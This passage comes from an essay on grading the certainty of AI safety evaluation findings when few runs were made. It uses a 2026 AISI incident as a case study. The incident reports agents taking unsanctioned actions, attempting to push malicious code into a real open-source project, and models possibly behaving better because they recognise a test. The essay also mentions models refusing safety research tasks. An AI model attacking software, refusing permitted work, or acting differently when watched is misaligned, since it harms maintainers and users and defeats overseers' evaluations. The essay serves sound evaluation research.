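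This is the best argument for treating a low run count as a source of bias, because the count and the formula together produce the error without any misconduct. But the reviewer needs to know which formula the evaluators used. If they published *c* and *n* for each scenario, the reviewer can calculate the corrected estimate, which leaves only imprecision. That imprecision may be severe, since both formulas give zero when the 20 runs contain no success, which happens 36% of the time.

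### Questions about selection and stopping

A risk-of-bias tool for AI evaluations should therefore include four questions about the runs. Together they go further than the Alberta tool's item on choosing answers.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs did the evaluators make? | The log accounts for every run, including pilots and crashes | The log contains runs that the paper doesn't mention |
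| Which runs did they report? | All of them, or a random sample | The batch with the highest or lowest rate |
| Who chose the runs, and when? | The evaluators followed a plan they wrote before testing | Someone with an interest in the result chose after seeing the scores |
| What ended the testing? | The planned number of runs, or a fixed budget | A significant result, or the first incident |

The number of runs in a paper doesn't show how the runs were selected or why they stopped. Suppose three teams each report four cases of misbehaviour in 20 runs. The first planned 20 runs and completed them. The second made 100 runs and published the batch of 20 with the most incidents. The third stopped at the fourth incident, so its corrected estimate is 3/19, or 16%, instead of 20%. All three papers report the same count and interval, but the second result is much less trustworthy than the first.

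A low run count is a reason to check for selection, because a 20-run test costs little to repeat until it gives the desired answer. But an honest team with little money would produce the same low count.

Once a reviewer has found selection, they can use the number of runs to judge how large the resulting bias could be. Higgins and colleagues tell reviewers to express concern only about bias large enough to matter. Choosing the highest-scoring of five batches might therefore justify a high-risk judgement at 20 runs per batch but not at 2,000.

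Stopping a test because of its results can cause bias, depending on what the evaluator claims. An evaluator who discovers that a model is attacking a real software project should stop the test, much as doctors stop a trial when one group is clearly doing better. If the evaluator publishes every run and claims only that the model can attack, the stopping rule does not bias that claim. It does bias the estimate if the evaluator divides one by the number of runs and presents the result as the model's attack rate.

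Many papers will not report the total number of runs or the reason for stopping. In RoB 2, the meaning of "no information" depends on the question. If investigators would be expected to report a fact, its absence is a reason for concern, but if the question is about signs of a problem, missing information is treated as no evidence of one. Any evaluator could report the number of runs and the reason for stopping in a sentence, and since 2010 CONSORT, medicine's reporting standard for randomised trials, has included an item on why the trial ended. A reviewer who can't find these facts should ask the evaluators for the log before making a judgement.

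## How the choice changes the grade of single-run safety findings

Suppose the log accounts for every run and nobody chose among the results. The reviewer still has to decide where to enter a low number of runs, and this decision alone can move a finding from high certainty to very low. There are four options:

- the bias scheme, in which few runs count as a risk of bias under the least-favourable rule, and nowhere else;
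- the imprecision scheme, in which they count only under imprecision;
- the double scheme, in which they count under both;
- the record-only scheme, in which the form records the number of runs but the reviewer deducts nothing for it.

A reviewer using the record-only scheme leaves the number of runs out of the bias judgement, as JBI does with its statistical questions, and does not rate imprecision. A reviewer who also rates imprecision is using the imprecision scheme.

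### Existence, rate, absence and comparison claims

The grades below start at high. This is an assumption, because AI evaluations have no agreed starting level, and a reviewer could defend a lower start. In medicine, observational studies start at low mainly because the groups they compare may differ in unmeasured ways. That reason doesn't apply to a single misbehaviour rate, which involves no comparison.

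Suppose a company would release a model freely if it misbehaved in fewer than 5% of runs, restrict it between 5% and 10%, and withhold it above 10%. Under Mustafa and colleagues' rules for diagnostic tests, the size of the deduction depends on how many thresholds the interval crosses. By analogy, the reviewer here deducts one level if the interval crosses the threshold in the claim, and two if it also crosses the other threshold. The risk-of-bias tool in the bias and double schemes requires 30 runs, the invented minimum used earlier, and a high risk of bias lowers the grade by one level. All the studies have accurate graders.

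| Claim | Evidence | 95% interval | Bias scheme | Imprecision scheme | Double scheme | Record-only scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | 1 incident in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| It does this in more than 10% of runs | 1 in 1 | 2.5% to 100% | Moderate | Low | Very low | High |
| It does this in fewer than 5% of runs | 0 in 20 | 0% to 17% | Moderate | Low | Very low | High |
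| It does this in more than 5% of runs | 12 in 100 | 6% to 20% | High | High | High | High |
| It does this in more than 10% of runs | 12 in 100 | 6% to 20% | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| One training method gives less safe models than another | One model per method, 1,000 prompts each | −5 to 17 points | High | Low | Low | High |

The intervals for single rates are exact. The last interval is the approximate one from the earlier comparison, including the assumed variation between training seeds.

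The claim that a model is capable of a behavior requires only that the behavior's rate be above zero. One real incident establishes that, however few runs there were. This assumes the scoring is sound, and a reviewer who doubts the scoring should record that as a risk of bias.

Guyatt and colleagues ask reviewers using GRADE to check the sample size when an effect is very large, because chance can make an effect in a tiny sample look larger than it is. One incident in one run is as extreme as a result can be, but the check doesn't apply to the existence claim, which doesn't estimate the size of an effect.

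The same run is very weak evidence for the claim that the model misbehaves in more than 10% of runs. The interval extends below both limits, so a reviewer takes off two levels. The reviewer in the opening example took off only one level for this interval, which is too lenient for a claim about how often the model sabotages research. GRADE guidance allows taking off three levels for extremely serious imprecision, so a reviewer could reasonably lower the grade to very low.

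With no incidents in 20 runs, the interval extends above both limits, so the claim that the rate is below 5% also loses two levels. GRADE's standard wording for low certainty is that the model *may* misbehave in fewer than 5% of runs. The bias scheme would grade the claim as moderate, which changes *may* to *probably*. That is too strong, because a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs still has a 12% chance of having no incidents in 20 runs.

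Twelve incidents in 100 runs give an interval from 6.4% to 20.0%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the reviewer does not lower the certainty of the claim that the rate exceeds 5%. The interval includes 10%, so the reviewer lowers the certainty of the claim that the rate exceeds 10% by one level. The table leaves out GRADE's check on total sample size. A study would need about 185 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 10% from the 5% limit, so a reviewer who had set that target beforehand would rate the certainty of both claims as moderate.

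The comparison of training methods has 2,000 runs, easily enough to pass the question about runs, but its interval includes a 5-point difference in either direction. If 5 points would matter to the company, the finding's grade drops two levels under the imprecision scheme but stays the same under the bias scheme, unless the bias tool counts trained models as well as runs.

The bias scheme gives the same moderate grade to all three claims from the small studies, although only one is well supported. The reviewer uses the tool to judge a study's result once, then applies that judgement to any claim based on that result.

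If the evidence started at low instead of high, many of these differences would disappear, because no grade can fall below very low. The imprecision and double schemes would then differ only on the claim that the model can do this, which the imprecision scheme would leave at low and the double scheme would lower to very low.

### Counting one weakness twice

Under the double scheme, the finding from 20 clean runs loses three levels of certainty. It falls from high to moderate because 20 is below the minimum of 30, then to low because the interval extends above 5%, and then to very low because it also extends above 10%. All three deductions result from the small number of runs, since none would apply if the same team had made 200 clean runs in the same way.

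Reviewers can check a study's grader, prompts and log, and should deduct for the faults they find there rather than infer bias from few runs. A defender of the double scheme could reply that few runs are often a sign of hurried work, and that the deduction for bias covers the other mistakes hurried evaluators make. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show that a particular study contains those mistakes.

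The least-favourable rule can also let a question about the number of runs hide a real bias. Suppose a second team also reports no incidents in 20 runs, but its grader misses half of all misbehaviour. The interval for the recorded rate ends at 17%, so the true rate could be as high as 34%.

| Evidence for a rate below 5% | Bias scheme | Imprecision scheme | Double scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20, accurate grader | Moderate | Low | Very low |
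| 0 in 20, grader misses half | Moderate | Very low | Very low |
| 0 in 200 from one team, accurate grader | High | High | High |
| 0 in 200 from one team, grader misses half | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

With 20 runs, the team with the accurate grader and the team with the faulty one get different grades only under the imprecision scheme. The other two schemes already rate both results at high risk of bias because of their run counts, so discovering the faulty grader doesn't lower the second team's rating any further. The reviewer could still separate the two by treating the second team's bias as very serious and taking off two levels, but this would have no effect under the double scheme because the grade is already at the bottom.

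### What replication does to the grades

Suppose nine more teams each run the model 20 times on fresh scenarios of the same kind, with accurate graders, and none sees an incident. For *N* clean runs, the exact interval ends at

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/*N*)

which is 16.8% for 20 runs and 1.8% for 200. The table shows how the grade for a rate below 5% changes as the clean sets accumulate.

| Sets of 20 clean runs | Upper limit | Bias scheme | Imprecision scheme | Double scheme |
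|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| 2 | 8.8% | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| 4 | 4.5% | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| 10 | 1.8% | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| 100 | 0.2% | Moderate | High | Moderate |

Under the imprecision scheme, the grade rises from low to high as the interval shrinks past the two limits. If the reviewer had planned for a true rate of 1%, distinguishing that from 5% would take about 163 runs, so ten sets would also pass the check on total sample size but four would not.

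Under the bias scheme, the grade never changes, because every study still fails the question about run counts. Under the double scheme, the deductions for imprecision are removed but the one for bias remains, so the grade rises no higher than moderate even after 2,000 clean runs.

If a single team had made 200 runs, however, its study would pass the question and get a high grade under every scheme. The bias and double schemes thus give a higher grade to 200 runs by one team than to 200 runs by ten teams. Most researchers would prefer the ten teams, because a mistake in one team's scenarios or grader would affect only a tenth of the runs.

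These grades assume that teams publish whatever they find. At a true rate of 5%, about 28 teams would produce ten clean sets between them. If only those ten were published, the upper limit of 1.8% would be far below the true rate.

If one of the 200 runs had produced an incident, the interval would run from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the claim that the rate is below 5% would remain at high certainty. The claim that the model can misbehave would also be at high certainty under the imprecision scheme, and the claim that it never misbehaves would be false. No number of clean runs could have established that claim, because the interval's upper limit never reaches zero.

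Evaluators can also use precision to decide how many runs to make. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The number of runs then varies within one evaluation by design, so an appraiser who required a fixed minimum would mark down the parts that needed the fewest runs. Stability is a risky criterion for rare misbehaviour, though, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not misbehaving in the first ten, and its observed rate would then look stable at zero.

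### The July 2026 incident

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with one alarming run, the kind of finding that the schemes grade differently. AISI and Anthropic followed up with replays and a wider test, so a reviewer can compare what the first event established with what the later work added.

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that these were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. It is therefore better to count runs than actions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Zero incidents in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 34%, so the July test is weak evidence that those five models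 are any safer.

The most serious behaviour, the attempt to get malicious code into a real project, occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Grading error is unlikely because staff read the transcript, a human maintainer caught the code, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. The run shows that Mythos 5 could attempt such an attack on the live internet with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off. But the exact interval for the rate runs from 0.06% to 12%, so we can't tell from the July test whether such attacks are rare or common, even in that test.

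The prompts were a separate problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions in ten Mythos 5 runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and that the model tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of them. Repeating the test with the same instructions would reproduce this effect, so it could bias an estimate for correctly specified tasks. The faulty instructions don't explain all the unsanctioned behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

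UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the later work as an attempt to find out why the attack happened. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of events, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, which gives an exact interval from 86% to 100%. Only adding an instruction not to attack lowered this, to three replays in 25.

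The replays show that clearer evidence about the target would probably not have stopped Mythos 5, while an explicit instruction usually would have. The original run could not have shown either result, because the model had only one set of information in that run. However, continuing was defined broadly to include preparing a further attack as well as attempting one.

The wider test covered 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs of each scenario per model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of 500 runs. If all the runs were independent, the interval would be 56% to 64%. Counting each scenario as one observation widens it to about 50% to 70%. Even the lower end of that range is far above the company's 10% limit.

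The next table grades six claims from the July test and the later work, considering only the number of runs.

| Claim | Evidence | Exact 95% interval | Bias scheme | Imprecision scheme | Double scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 can attempt such an attack | July test, 1 run of 43 | 0.06% to 12% | Moderate or high | High | Moderate or high |
| It does so in fewer than 5% of runs of that test | July test, 1 of 43 | 0.06% to 12% | High | Low | Low |
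| It takes some unsanctioned action in more than 10% of runs of that test | July test, 9 of 43 | 10% to 36% | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Despite all 16 clarifications, it usually continues from the point just before submission | Replays, 25 of 25 | 86% to 100% | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| It tries to deliver malicious code in more than 10% of runs on similar simulated scenarios | Wider test, about 300 of 500 | 56% to 64% | High | High | High |
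| Opus 5.5 does so in fewer than 5% of runs on such scenarios | Wider test, 0 of 300 | 0% to 1.2% | High | High | High |

The record-only scheme would leave all six at high.

The bias scheme has no clear grade for the first claim, because the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is one run or 43, and only 43 meets the minimum of 30. The imprecision scheme avoids this choice, since the interval excludes zero either way.

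The bias scheme also gives high certainty to the claim that the attack occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, because 43 runs are enough to pass, even though the interval extends to 12%. The scheme wrongly lowers the certainty of the replay result because there were 25 replays instead of 30, although that result is far more decisive than it needs to be.

The exact interval for unsanctioned actions of any kind, calculated from Anthropic's figures, starts at 10.04%, just above the company's 10% limit. The runs were not fully independent, so the true interval is wider and almost certainly includes 10%. The reviewer should therefore lower the grade by one level.

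### Doubts that more replays would not remove

Once a reviewer has dealt with the number of runs, other weaknesses of the test become easier to see. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of 200 runs. In 153 of the 200 runs, it reached its text limit before the test was due to end, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its rates could be higher in longer tests. Although 200 runs would pass any likely minimum, this is a bias, because repeating the test with the same limit would cut runs short again.

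Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, classified all the outputs, including its own, so a consistent error in its classifications would affect every rate in the study. A reviewer would want to know how often human readers of the same transcripts agreed with it.

Opus 5.5's result of zero in 300 runs is precise, and its 225 replays of the July transcript also contained no continued attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the runs. The good result may therefore partly reflect the models recognising the test.

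According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. More runs of the same scenarios would narrow the interval around zero but wouldn't settle this disagreement. For a claim about how Opus 5.5 behaves in ordinary use, the reviewer should lower the certainty for indirectness, whichever scheme they use for run counts.

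Awareness can also raise a rate. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of its runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning contained statements that its tool results were fabricated. If it would behave more carefully with real targets, the simulated rate is too high.

GPT-5.5 attempted delivery in none of its 500 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the rate of attempts. But its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles rather than harm. The rate could be much higher in a setting with fewer obstacles, so the result may not be reassuring beyond this test.

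Anthropic's own replays are harder to grade because Kumari doesn't report how many runs produced Mythos 5's 83% attack rate. The smallest number of runs that could give 83% is six, with five attacks, and the exact interval would then be 36% to almost 100%. With 100 runs, it would be about 74% to 90%. Both intervals support the claim that Mythos 5 attacks from that point more than 10% of the time, but only the second supports the claim that it attacks more than half the time.

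The same problem affects reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. Two of the models often refused to engage with the safety work, and a model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. If a model refuses in 10 of 20 runs and works honestly in the other 10, the upper limit for sabotage among the tasks it accepts is 31%, not the 17% calculated from all 20 runs.

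In a later round of sabotage tests, UK AISI said its results could not show that models will never undermine safety work, because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the tests and behaved differently. Adding scenarios would reduce the first problem, but a model that recognises tests could recognise the new ones too.

### Missed warnings and weak reassurance

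The bias scheme makes the same deduction for a low run count regardless of the interval. As a result, it lowers the grade of a well-documented incident, which leads readers to dismiss a real warning. It also gives moderate certainty to a safety claim based on 20 clean runs, which leads them to accept weak reassurance.

Because 20 clean runs are weak evidence of safety, less safe models can pass such a test. Suppose half the models that developers submit for testing misbehave in 1% of runs and the other half in 10%. About 82% of the safer models would get through 20 runs without an incident, and so would 12% of the less safe ones. Of the models that passed, 13% would have the 10% rate. If the test required 200 clean runs, almost none of the models that passed would have that rate.

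The record-only scheme is the most likely to produce false reassurance, because its grade stays high however wide the interval is. A careful reader would notice the number of runs on the form, but many readers see only the grade. The scheme treats warnings fairly, but it also gives high certainty to a claim that a model misbehaves often, even when the only evidence is that it did so once.

Supporters of the double scheme could argue that safety findings should be graded strictly. That argument works for the 20 clean runs, which nobody should rely on to release a model, but it works badly for a lone incident, because doubting evidence of danger is not cautious. The double scheme also gives other teams less reason to replicate small studies, since replication could never raise the grade above moderate.

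The imprecision scheme treats warnings and reassurance differently only when their intervals relate differently to the claim, but it can still mislead. A reader who sees "high certainty" beside the July attack may think that Mythos 5 attacks often, unless the grade comes with the words "can attempt". A reviewer who sets the limits after seeing the results can choose limits that the interval does not include. And the comparison of the two training methods would have kept its high grade if the reviewer had used the interval based on prompts alone.

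### Excluding studies at high risk of bias

The choice of scheme matters more when reviewers exclude studies. Many reviewers restrict their main analysis to studies at low risk of bias. This is reasonable if the excluded studies have systematic errors, but if they are excluded only for having few runs, the review loses good data.

Suppose ten teams make 20 runs each and find ten incidents in total, while an eleventh team makes 100 runs and finds five. All of them use accurate graders and publish all their results. Together they have 15 incidents in 300 runs, a rate of 5%, with an exact interval from 2.8% to 8.1%. This supports a claim that the rate is below 10%. If the reviewer excludes the ten small studies for imprecision, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval widens to between 1.6% and 11.3% and no longer supports the claim.

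Excluding small studies can also introduce bias if they differ from the large ones. Evaluators usually run long agent tasks fewer times than short tasks because long tasks cost more. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and a typical study has 500 runs if the tasks are short and ten if they are long. A review that required at least 30 runs would include only the short tasks and report a rate of about 1%. That figure would be seriously misleading about agents in general, even if every included study was sound. The review could avoid this by reporting the two kinds of task separately and giving the long tasks a wide interval.

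In the July case, a reviewer who treated the attack as a study of one run would exclude it and keep the wider test, leaving hundreds of runs, all in simulations. The excluded run is the only one in AISI's tests in which Mythos 5 is known to have tried to get a real maintainer to accept malicious code. It therefore provides more direct evidence than any of the replays about whether the model would do this outside a simulation.

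A reviewer may still want protection against dramatic anecdotes, since a publicised incident can easily draw attention away from hundreds of uneventful runs. It is better to keep the incident as evidence that the behaviour is possible, check the transcript and the log, and leave it out of any estimate of the rate unless the other runs from the same test are included. Excluding all small studies would also protect against anecdotes, but it would discard true incidents along with false ones.
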